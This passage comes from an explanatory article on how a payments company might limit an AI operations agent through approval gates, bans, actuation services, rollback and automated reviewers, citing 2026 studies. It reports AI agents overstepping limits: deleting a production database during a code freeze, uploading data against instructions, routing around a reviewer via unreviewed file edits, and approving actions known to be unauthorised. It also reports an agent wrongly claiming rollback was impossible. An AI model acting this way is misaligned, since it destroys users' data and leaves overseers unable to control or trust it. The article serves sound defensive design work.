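The rule also leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting correct proposals. Suppose the engineer rejects one correct drain in five, and each rejection prolongs the outage by 35 minutes, adding $1,050 in fees. Since 98% of proposals are correct, this adds 0.98 × 0.2 × $1,050, or about $206, to the average cost of asking. Asking for approval of a drain would then cost about $306 to prevent a loss of $300.

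Yu and colleagues account for both kinds of reviewer error. They tested their rule on software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. Sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on those cases. In their test, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time to break even. By the same rule, an engineer who judges drains correctly 90% of the time would lower the accuracy of an agent that is right 98% of the time. Requiring approval could still save Larch money, because approving a bad drain costs far more than refusing a good one.

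### If nobody knows the error rate

The 2% in Larch's examples is a guess, and estimating *p* properly will take months of observed proposals. Until then, Larch can calculate how low *p* would have to be for the agent to act alone, which is *D* / (*d* × *L*).

The answer is 4% for rolling back one cell, about 0.7% for the drain, and 0.01%, or one mistake in 10,000, for the database rollback. By a standard rule of thumb, Larch would need about 30,000 proposals in a row without an error to show an error rate that low, so in practice the database rollback will always need approval.

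Published results suggest that 2% is optimistic. Dai and colleagues introduced eleven kinds of fault into a practice system of 41 small services. A language model that chose repairs without any check on risk had a false remediation rate of 21.4%, which is the share of its actions that failed or made matters worse. At that rate, requiring approval for Larch's single-cell rollback would prevent an average loss of $535, so the agent should ask. The comparison is rough, because a repair that does nothing costs much less than $5,000. But 21.4% is far enough above 4% that Larch decides the agent will ask before every change at first, including those with a higher ceiling.

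An estimate of *p* can also stop applying when conditions change. Yu and colleagues therefore measure how far each new case is from the data behind the estimate. If the distance is too great, their system treats the chance of error as at least one half, which usually sends the case to a person. When they moved the software to ten other river stations, it flagged every case. Reviewing everything gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten, but only with perfect reviewers and no limit on their time. For Larch, an unfamiliar kind of outage is a good reason for the agent to ask an engineer, but the agent will save engineers little work if it classes every outage as unfamiliar.

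### Losses that Larch cannot bear

Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent wrongly proposes to delete all the payment records, and that the loss would be $50 million, the value of the whole company. Requiring approval would prevent an average loss of 0.000001 × 0.5 × $50 million, which is $25. Since asking costs $100, under the rule the agent could delete the records alone.

The arithmetic is correct as an average over a million companies, but Larch is one company, and if it closes, the time it saved on other approvals can't make up for the loss. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* deals with a similar problem by setting a separate limit for each critical type of error, so good results elsewhere can't offset exceeding one of them. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss is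 below one limit and the probability of a loss larger than a set amount is below another. The second limit can block an action that carries a remote chance of ruin even when its expected loss is acceptable.

The second test still needs a probability, and nobody can measure a probability as small as one in a million from Larch's records. Larch therefore bans a few actions outright, whatever the estimated risk and whoever approves. The agent may not delete payment records or their backups. It also may not change its own permissions or switch off its own logs, because either would weaken every other limit. Requiring approval would be too weak a safeguard for these actions if reviewers miss half the errors. When the company needs to delete records, for example because the law requires it, engineers use their own tools.

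Bans can cover a type of command or a type of harm. Microsoft's engineers block all deletions, which is easy to enforce but also stops the agent from clearing temporary files off a full disk. Larch's ban allows that, but depends on an accurate list of where payment records are kept. It also has to cover more than delete commands, since overwriting a record also destroys it. Microsoft's engineers found a related gap in their own system, where the agent could perform a blocked action through a different channel.

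### Small risks add up

Larch's rule applies to one proposal at a time. If each action has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in twenty actions is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. In a hundred actions, it is about 63%.

Larch can use this to set a weekly limit on the actions the agent takes alone. If it wants the chance of an unapproved mistake in any week to stay below 10%, the agent may take ten actions alone, which gives a chance of 9.6%, and must ask before the eleventh. Larch also limits the damage by requiring the agent to ask before every change for the rest of the month once its own mistakes have used half the month's error budget. One mistaken rollback could lose 15,000 payments, about 35% of that budget, and three would exceed it.

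However, errors are often not independent. If a monitoring fault makes every cell look broken, the agent may propose draining all four for the same wrong reason. Shared causes like this make the chance of at least one error lower than 18%, but when an error does occur, several may occur at once. Counting actions by the week would not help, because four drains are well within ten. Larch therefore adds a rule that only one cell may be drained at a time, whoever drains it.

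One mistake can also lead to another. An agent that wrongly drains a cell may see the extra load on other cells and treat it as a new fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors that spread this way between unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything when the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, it may be cheapest to review only some actions. In the book's example, the harm from an action is only a third of the cost of review, yet the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. That share depends on how fast errors are assumed to spread.

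*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The design limits repeated failures with a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and hands the incident to a person. It does this after several failed repairs of the same component, after several refused requests, or when a change does not improve the measurement that triggered the alert. The last condition is especially useful for Larch because it can stop a mistaken agent after one action.

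A limit of this kind works best as a plain count or condition outside the model. Dai and colleagues instead trained their system to keep false remediations within 10%, with a separate check on each action. In testing the rate was 11.2%, which was the best result of any method they tried but still over the limit.

### Where Google and Microsoft draw the line

Google divides authority by how serious the situation is, while Microsoft's engineers divide it by type of command. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* divides it by both type of command and environment. In production, where customers use the service, its rules match Microsoft's. In development, the agent may make changes alone but needs approval to delete.

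| | Agent acts alone | Person approves | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Operator | Mitigations in minor incidents | Critical operations, and actions whose risk has risen | Not published |
| Microsoft's engineers | Reads | All writes | All deletions |
| *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, in production | Reads, dry runs and proposed code changes | All other changes | All deletions |

Google's division is closer to Larch's cost rule because it depends on how much could go wrong. But a minor incident could still prompt a major action, such as a drain at a busy hour. Google's separate safety check covers such cases. If an agent requests to act at L3 and the check finds a raised risk score or an abnormal state in the live system, the check lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer.

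Microsoft's division is easier for an outsider to understand and verify, but it requires the same approval for a restart as for shutting down a critical machine. By Larch's figures, requiring approval for each rollback of a single cell would cost an average of $50 more than letting the agent act alone.

Microsoft's engineers regard their rule as temporary. If every meaningful action needs approval, they write, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time." An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident. Requiring approval for each call would leave the agent no autonomy, but if a person approved only the overall plan, the individual steps would go unchecked.

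The objection to requiring approval is weaker for a single outage than for a large number of changes. On Tuesday, a three-minute approval would have delayed the agent's drain from 14:09 to 14:12, and the drain would still have prevented about 1,400 failed payments instead of 1,700. But forty approvals a day at three minutes each would take two hours of an engineer's time, and the engineer may not read the fortieth restart request closely.

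The companies also differ on whether approval should ever end. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe L2 as either a response to a failed safety check or a short stage while people learn to trust the controls. Microsoft's engineers want far more actions to run unattended but would keep human review for irreversible ones with serious consequences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes its minimum approval requirements permanent, however much autonomy the agent earns elsewhere. Larch's figures support keeping approval for the database rollback, because no realistic record could show an error rate below one in 10,000.

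### Tasks that do not need an agent

Some tasks on Larch's list don't need an autonomy level because a script can do them. Malesevic and Heiser's principle of leaving successful automation in place also covers work that a team could easily automate without AI, as long as the result meets business needs.

The experiment by Dai and colleagues gives some support for this. A plain runbook, which applied a fixed repair to each type of fault, resolved 76.1% of incidents with a false remediation rate of 18.3%. The unchecked language model did worse on both measures, at 72.4% and 21.4%. The test favoured the runbook, since every fault was one of eleven known types and had a single cause. Their own system did best, resolving 78.6% with a false remediation rate of 11.2%, but it passed 36.5% of its decisions to a person.

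Larch therefore writes the rollback script that would have dealt with Tuesday's outage. Before rolling back, the script checks that the release did not change the database's structure. The agent starts work on a change only if payments are still failing after the script finishes, or if the failures never reached the script's 20% threshold, as when a release breaks one payment in ten.

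## Building the limits into the production system

Larch now has a tier and a maximum autonomy level for each action, and a short list of bans. The quickest way to apply these limits would be to write them into the agent's instructions. The model would then read "never drain a cell above 75% load" at the start of every incident and would usually comply.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, although it had been told to touch nothing. In a milder case at Microsoft, an agent that needed to read a screenshot sent it to a free text-recognition website, although its instructions forbade this. It was only a test image, but it could have been a customer's. Microsoft's engineers now block outgoing connections by default, using controls outside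 the environment where the agent's tools run, so the upload fails even if the agent attempts it.

A rule in the agent's instructions limits what the agent can do only if the system that receives its commands enforces the rule. Larch can set its load balancer to accept drain commands only from a program that has checked the load first. If the agent then misreads a rule or follows a malicious sentence in a log file, it might request the wrong drain, but the load balancer will still accept commands only from that program.

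Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, compared two agents on a small practice application with deliberate faults. One could run any command, while the other could only propose seven kinds of action, such as restarting or draining a service, and a separate program checked and carried out each proposal. Bindschaedler counted an action as harmful if it made errors or response times more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. The unrestricted agent caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents and the restricted agent in none of 30, though with so few incidents the restricted agent's true rate could be as high as 12%. In a harsher simulation, the restriction reduced the harm rate from 77% to 24%, and adding a second model to review each plan reduced it to 4%. Restricting the commands removes the worst actions, but an agent can still choose the wrong one from those that remain.

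### One drain, step by step

At Google, agents make changes through a separate actuation service, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call Actus. An agent cannot run the script that drains a cell, so it has to send the service a request. Larch builds a small version of this service.

One Sunday night, Larch's cells are at 40% load and 5% of the payments in cell B start to fail, too few to trigger the rollback script. Suppose the agent has by now earned permission to drain a cell on its own at loads this low. It picks the drain from the service's list of tools and submits a request with the cell's name and the incident number. The service turns the request into a concrete plan that specifies the load balancer to change, the cell's current share of the traffic (25%) and its new share (zero). The checks that follow apply to this plan, regardless of what the agent wrote about its intentions.

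The service then performs a dry run, which reports what an action would change without changing it. Google requires every system that agents use to support dry runs. Larch's dry run should show only one cell falling to zero. If the agent had left the cell's name blank and the tool treated a blank as every cell, the dry run would show all four falling to zero, and the service would reject the plan.

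Next, the service confirms that the incident is still open, which prevents the agent from acting on an outage that ended an hour ago. It looks for conflicting actions, such as an engineer draining cell A. It then checks spare capacity and finds that the other three cells would rise only to 53%. Since every check passes, the service drains cell B and keeps reading the load balancer's state until it confirms that the traffic has moved.

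The conflict check has to cover the facts an action relies on as well as the things it changes. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on one live Kubernetes cluster. The first was replacing a faulty version of a program wherever it found one. The second was preparing a trial release of one of the same services and copied the faulty version seconds before the first agent fixed it. Both agents reported success, but the trial release would have failed as soon as it received customer traffic. A check for two changes to the same item would have missed this conflict because the agents had changed different things.

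Lyu and colleagues address conflicts between agents by notifying an agent when something it has read changes and letting the model judge whether its plan still holds. On ten workloads designed to produce conflicts, uncoordinated agents passed 13% of trials. With notifications, the agents came within 5% of the results of running them one at a time, and finished 1.4 times as fast. Larch instead lets only one agent work on changes at a time, which is feasible because it has few incidents.

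Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Google's service works, because Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not publish how many requests it refuses, sends to a person or wrongly allows. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Bilal and colleagues, 2026), a review of research, found that every production result for operations agents came from the operator that had built the agent, and that nobody had replicated one independently. The review also found less evidence for safeguards on agents that change systems than on agents that only read them.

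### When the risk rises

Suppose the same fault appears on a weekday afternoon at 60% load. The agent again asks to act alone, but the drain is now in Tier 2. The service lowers the request to L2 and holds the finished plan until the on-call engineer approves it. At 80% load, the remaining cells could not carry the traffic, so the service refuses the drain and gives the reason. Bindschaedler's system also returns a reason with each refusal, and the agent may revise its plan up to three times. At Larch, if the service refuses a drain for lack of capacity, the agent should propose halving the cell's traffic instead.

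An approval can go out of date. If the engineer takes fifteen minutes to answer, the load may have risen from 60% to 78%, so the service repeats its checks just before it acts.

The score that triggers a downgrade also needs a fixed scale. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, simulate each proposed action on a simplified copy of the service and then calculate how safely the team could reverse it:

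Rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B* is the action's simulated blast radius, *B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed during the incident, and *r* is the reversibility of that type of action on a scale from 0 to 1. An action runs without approval if its confidence is at least 0.6. But if the agent proposes only one action, *B* equals *B*max and the confidence is *r*. Restoring an old configuration, with an *r* of 0.9, would then run without approval however many services it might harm. Larch avoids this problem by comparing each drain with the measured capacity of the other cells.

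### Limiting what one mistake can do

The checks will sometimes pass a bad plan, so Larch adds other limits around them.

The agent gets its own identity. If it logged in as the on-call engineer, it would have all the engineer's permissions, including permission to delete payment records, and Larch's ban would again depend on the agent's instructions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that one mistaken prompt to an agent with a developer's standing credentials could bring down services worldwide. A separate identity also lets other systems block the agent from actions reserved for people, and lets the logs record which changes the agent made.

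Several people with different permissions share Larch's agent. A support worker who may only read logs should not be able to drain a cell by asking the agent to do it. Microsoft's rule is that the agent can never widen the authority of the person it is working for.

Even the agent's own permissions should last only as long as the task. In Microsoft's design, a tool receives a placeholder instead of a password or key. A program outside the agent's environment exchanges the placeholder for a real credential, which works for one call, one destination and one operation. At Larch, permission to drain cell B would end with that drain, so the agent could not mistakenly use it on cell D an hour later. This does not prevent a mistake within the task, such as draining cell B when cell C is the faulty one.

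Rate limits stop an agent from repeating the same action over and over. An agent might drain a cell, see payments recover, return the traffic, see payments fail and drain the cell again. Each step would pass every check, but the constant switching would disrupt payments all night. Larch allows two drains of the same cell in an hour and then hands the incident to the engineer. Malik's network agents at Microsoft are limited in how often they may act and how many devices they may affect at once.

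Staged execution applies a change in parts and stops if the service gets worse. In an outage like Tuesday's, where a cell loses 100 payments a minute, Larch could move a quarter of its traffic at once and another quarter each minute after that. About 150 more payments would fail than with an immediate drain. But if the other cells became overloaded after the first step, only a quarter of the traffic would need to go back. Larch stages its drains when load is above 50%, because the extra traffic is then more likely to cause trouble.

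Finally, people need a way to stop all the agents at once. In a large outage, nobody may know whether an agent is making matters worse. Google's "Red Button" lets engineers pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 from every agent. Withdrawing L3 is the mildest option, since the agents can still investigate and propose changes. The button has to act on the actuation service because an agent might not follow a message telling it to stop.

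A pause can leave a job half done. If Larch stops a staged drain after two steps, half of the faulty cell's traffic is still going to it. Larch decides in advance that a pause will leave the traffic where it is and that the engineer will see the remaining steps. Bindschaedler's program records each step as it goes, so that after a crash it can finish or reverse an interrupted plan.

### What a rollback cannot restore

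*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a system exactly: a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever performs the undo already has permission to write that state back, and nobody outside the system has seen the change, received anything from it or acted on it.

Larch's drain meets the first two conditions because the service records the cell's 25% share and can restore it. It meets the third only if nothing goes wrong. If the drain overloads the other cells for two minutes, resetting the load balancer will not recover the failed payments or the customers who went to another shop.

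People can therefore disagree about how reversible an action is. Sufi, working with an AI's suggestions, rated 148 tools and matched the project's draft ratings on only 75. Sufi rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to undo than the draft did. Cai and colleagues give a drain a reversibility of only 0.20 out of 1, while Larch gives it the best score on its scale. Larch's score covers only resetting the traffic, so its blast radius scores have to account for the payments lost before the reset.

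Undoing an agent's change can also erase changes that other people made after it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file and then a second writer edited it too. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions instead removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another test, undoing the latest change to a code project removed a colleague's contribution from the recorded history and left the agent's earlier one in place.

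Rolling back a release carries the same danger, because it can also remove fixes released after the fault. Google calls this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed change to code).

Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend two alternatives. One is a feature flag, a switch that turns off one piece of code and leaves the rest of the release running. The other is a patch that an AI writes and deploys. A flag helps only if a developer added it beforehand. A patch written during an outage would be the least tested code in the service. Larch asks its developers to put flags around changes to payment processing, and its actuation service sends an engineer any rollback that would remove other releases.

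It is best to hold an agent's messages to outsiders until its work is finished. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) queues outgoing messages and reviews the whole task before releasing them. In the paper's example, an agent reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a chat message. Each step looks harmless alone, but the message might reveal the key. The system stopped all 45 risky tasks in the paper's test before any harm got out, compared with 14 for methods based on existing defences. Larch can queue its emails to shops in this way, but it cannot queue a drain, because a drain does nothing for customers until it reaches the live load balancer.

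### Agents with built-in undo

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that undoes its repairs if they make an incident worse. The system records the state of the service before each attempted repair, then runs up to 20 commands. It scores the severity of the incident from the number of alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. If the score is worse than before the attempt, it reverses the commands, starting with the last, and tries another plan. It rejects commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

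STRATUS solved nine of 13 test problems. A version that retried without undoing its failed attempts solved three, and a version with only one attempt solved two. Failed repairs had left the service in a state that later repairs could rarely fix. The sample is small, and the model was GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models. A better model would probably need fewer retries and so gain less from undoing failed attempts.

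The design ensures that a failed attempt leaves the service no worse than it was before, but customers are using the service during the attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. At Larch, the undo would not recover payments that failed in between, so the actuation service still has to check capacity before a drain.

STRATUS also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that every undo works perfectly. Later designs relax these assumptions. Lyu and colleagues let several agents work at once by registering the reverse of each change before the change runs. Bindschaedler requires each traffic drain to come with the step that returns the traffic, and the system alerts a person if an undo fails partway.

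Retries carry their own risk because some actions are harmful to repeat. Setting a cell's traffic to zero twice has the same effect as doing it once, but sending a refund twice pays the customer twice.

Undoing changes across several kinds of system is much less developed. One task might edit a file, add a database record and call another company's website, and these systems keep old versions differently or not at all. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), researchers have not studied coordinated rollback when a single agent has acted on such a mix of systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

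Larch therefore lets the agent make only changes that the team has rehearsed undoing, and repeats the rehearsals every month. It doesn't rely on the agent to say whether a change can be undone. After deleting Lemkin's database, Replit's agent said a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

### What the limits cost

Every action that Larch adds to the service needs a dry run, a tested undo and a list of the other actions it could conflict with. Larch starts with four actions: draining a cell, reducing its traffic, returning its traffic, and rolling back a release in one cell. For anything else, the agent writes a proposal and an engineer does the work. Some of this effort would be worthwhile even without agents, because people also sometimes drain the wrong cell, and Google's service applies the same capacity checks and rate limits to them.

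The checks take little time. Cai and colleagues' simulation added about eight seconds to each action. In an outage like Tuesday's, Larch would lose about 14 payments during that delay, compared with 300 during a three-minute approval. In Bindschaedler's experiments, the language models took 13 seconds to choose and review a plan, which was longer than the checks took. Some services that could restart themselves in about 10 seconds took 23 seconds with an agent.

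Strict limits also block good repairs. When Cai and colleagues raised the confidence required for an action from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, but the share of faults repaired within five minutes also fell, from 94% to 65%. The share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%. They recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70, but they tested only five kinds of fault in one practice application, which is a weak basis for setting a payments company's threshold.

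Some emergencies justify breaking a sound rule. Suppose cell B starts charging customers twice on the Friday before Christmas. The service would block an attempt to drain it because the other cells lack the capacity, and halving its traffic would only halve the number of double charges. An engineer might reasonably decide to lose payments rather than charge people twice. Larch gives the on-call engineer, but not the agent, an emergency override that skips only the check that failed.

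The checks can also fail in the same outage as the service. The capacity check needs current load figures, and the monitoring system that supplies them may be down. Incomplete data can be worse than none, because it may make a dangerous action look safe. Bindschaedler's system uses records of individual requests to work out which services depend on each other. When it kept only half of those records, it identified only 46% of the connections, so it might restart a service without protecting others that relied on it.

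If the data is missing or out of date, Larch's service sends the request to an engineer. The agent can therefore do least in the worst outages, when the engineers are busiest. Larch accepts this limitation. It runs the actuation service and the pause control on machines outside the four payment cells, and keeps a direct route to the load balancer for engineers only. The engineers practise draining a cell by hand in case the service is down too.

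## Making human approval catch mistakes

At 60% load, Larch's actuation service holds a drain until the on-call engineer approves or rejects it, a step called an approval gate. Larch's cost rule assumed the engineer would catch half of the agent's wrong proposals. Experiments from 2026 suggest that people who approve an agent's actions one at a time may catch far fewer, and that their attention fades as they review more requests.

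### Why people approve without checking

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An engineer shows automation bias by approving an agent's suggestion to drain cell B while a graph on the same screen shows cell C failing. This can happen on the first request of a shift, before fatigue sets in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make both problems worse, because an agent produces more material than anyone can read and the people who check it lose practice at doing the work themselves.

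Reviews of agents' code fit this pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review as they gained experience. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved during that time, in which case some of the extra approvals were right.

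Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, avoided that problem by planting the faults themselves. They gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 these faults. For 79% of the faults they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking an engineer "are you sure?" would probably catch few mistakes.

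A visible failure made participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but Larch still shouldn't expect last week's bad drain to keep its engineers alert this week.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a much larger test with its coding agent, Claude Code, and described it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment, approving or rejecting the agent's commands as they went. Partway through each session, one clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only the text of the request had changed,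 so approving it did no damage.

The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. (An automated reviewer is a separate program or model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed action before it runs.) The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

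Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them, about 5%. Using both auto mode and the testers would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who checks the same command for the same signs of danger catches very little that the automated check misses.

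With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. A bigger concern is that the result may not apply to Larch. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so a bad command couldn't harm them, while Larch's engineers would have to deal with the consequences. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. It doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, which would show how much of the 13.6% was detection and how much was luck.

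People did far better in a different setting, tested by Yan (2026) in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. One group of 34 had to approve or reject each of the assistant's 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions, and the group blocked 59.6% of those seven. Participants read a plain-language description of each action, and the whole study took about eleven minutes. Because more than a third of the actions were bad, they also had much more reason to stay alert than an engineer whose agent is right 98% of the time.

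Asking less often did not by itself make people more careful. Another 35 participants set rules in advance for which actions to allow, block or ask about. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The comparison is imperfect because these participants saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

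### What people approve in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of plans for a whole task. The difference suggests that people read plans more carefully. A plan arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task, and it describes an aim the user can compare with their own. A request to run a single command interrupts the user in the middle of something else.

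The figures do not prove this. Most single commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be nearly right. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so a rejection doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan. Settling the question would require planting the same mistake in plans and in single commands, then counting how often people catch it in each.

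Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than its experiment. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed them well.

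### What weak approval does to the cost rule

Larch's cost rule compares the loss that approval prevents, *p* × *d* × *L*, with the cost of asking, *D*, which is $100 for a drain at 60% load. If the engineer catches 13.6% of mistakes instead of half, approval prevents an average loss of

0.02 × 0.136 × $30,000 = $81.60

This is less than the $100 it costs. The result depends heavily on the detection rate.

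| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Loss prevented per request |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | $30 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | $81.60 |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers early in a session | $102 |
| 50% | Larch's assumption | $300 |
| 59.6% | Yan's participants | $357.60 |

At 13.6%, the rule requires Larch to let the agent drain the cell alone, because the approval now prevents too little harm to justify three minutes of failed payments. But the agent is as likely to make an error as before, and an error would do as much damage, so Larch needs a better check.

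A three-minute approval would pay for itself only if the engineer caught more than one mistake in six. Larch can also make approval cheaper with a clearer request. If that cut the wait from three minutes to one, *D* would fall from $100 to $40, and approval would be worth its cost even if the engineer caught only 13.6% of mistakes.

The agent should still ask before rolling back a release across a database change, because even weak approval prevents an average loss of $1,360 per request. But the mistakes the engineer misses would cost an average of $8,640 per request, so copying the database first matters even more than asking.

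### How automated reviewers go wrong

An automated reviewer can check actions in seconds, without fatigue. In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only actions and edits to files inside the user's project go ahead without review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a model reviews everything else. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them and decides whether to allow them.

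This process wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

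*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with AmPermBench, a set of 128 operations tasks. The user's aim in each task is clear, but the request leaves some doubt about which items the agent may touch, how many, or how risky the setting is. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes four kinds of task: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old files. Each has 32 versions, which combine four degrees of clarity, four sizes of blast radius and two levels of risk.

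The agent made 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond the user's authority. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81%), partly because 36.8% of all the changes never reached the reviewer. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. The reviewer examined the remaining 160 changes, letting through 70.3% of the bad ones and blocking 31.9% of the good ones.

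Ji and colleagues say that their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads are so different. In Anthropic's experiment with testers, the danger was plain from the command. In AmPermBench, the forbidden item sits beside a permitted one of the same kind, and the command to delete either looks the same. Nobody has published a test of people on these tasks, so the 81% does not show that a person would do better.

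### Stating what the agent may do

An automated reviewer can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the AmPermBench tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three automated reviewers missed between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. But for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a project without saying to leave other people's files alone.

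Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted owner, environment and part of the software. They resubmitted the same recorded actions to the same reviewers.

| Reviewer | Bad actions missed, original request | Bad actions missed, scope stated | Good actions blocked, original request | Good actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
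| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The miss rates cover the 132 actions that broke an unstated rule. Both kinds of error fell once reviewers had the rule, which suggests that they had been guessing. Without the rule, Codex and Qwen Code did no better with a more powerful model. Claude Code missed fewer bad actions with one, but only because the model refused to answer, which the product treats as a block. Across ten model settings, telling the reviewer more about the items at stake cut the miss rate from 9% to 1% when the rule was present, but didn't reduce misses when it was missing.

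Stating the agents' scope also helped. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. However, they wrote the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were complete and correct, while a real team's would have gaps. Codex also sometimes recognised that it lacked authority for an action but approved it anyway because the risk seemed moderate.

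Larch has already written most of what its reviewer needs. The entry for a drain lists the permitted cells, the load range and the requirement for an open incident, so the actuation service can attach the entry to each proposal.

### Showing what an action will do

The text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. For example, an agent asked to delete temporary files and rebuild a program might run a standard command that reads its instructions from a file in the project. Depending on the project, those instructions could delete only temporary files or delete the source code. A human or automated reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

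*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace with no network connection. Caper then produces a short report listing the files the command changed, any passwords or keys it read and any connections it attempted. A model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stand; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

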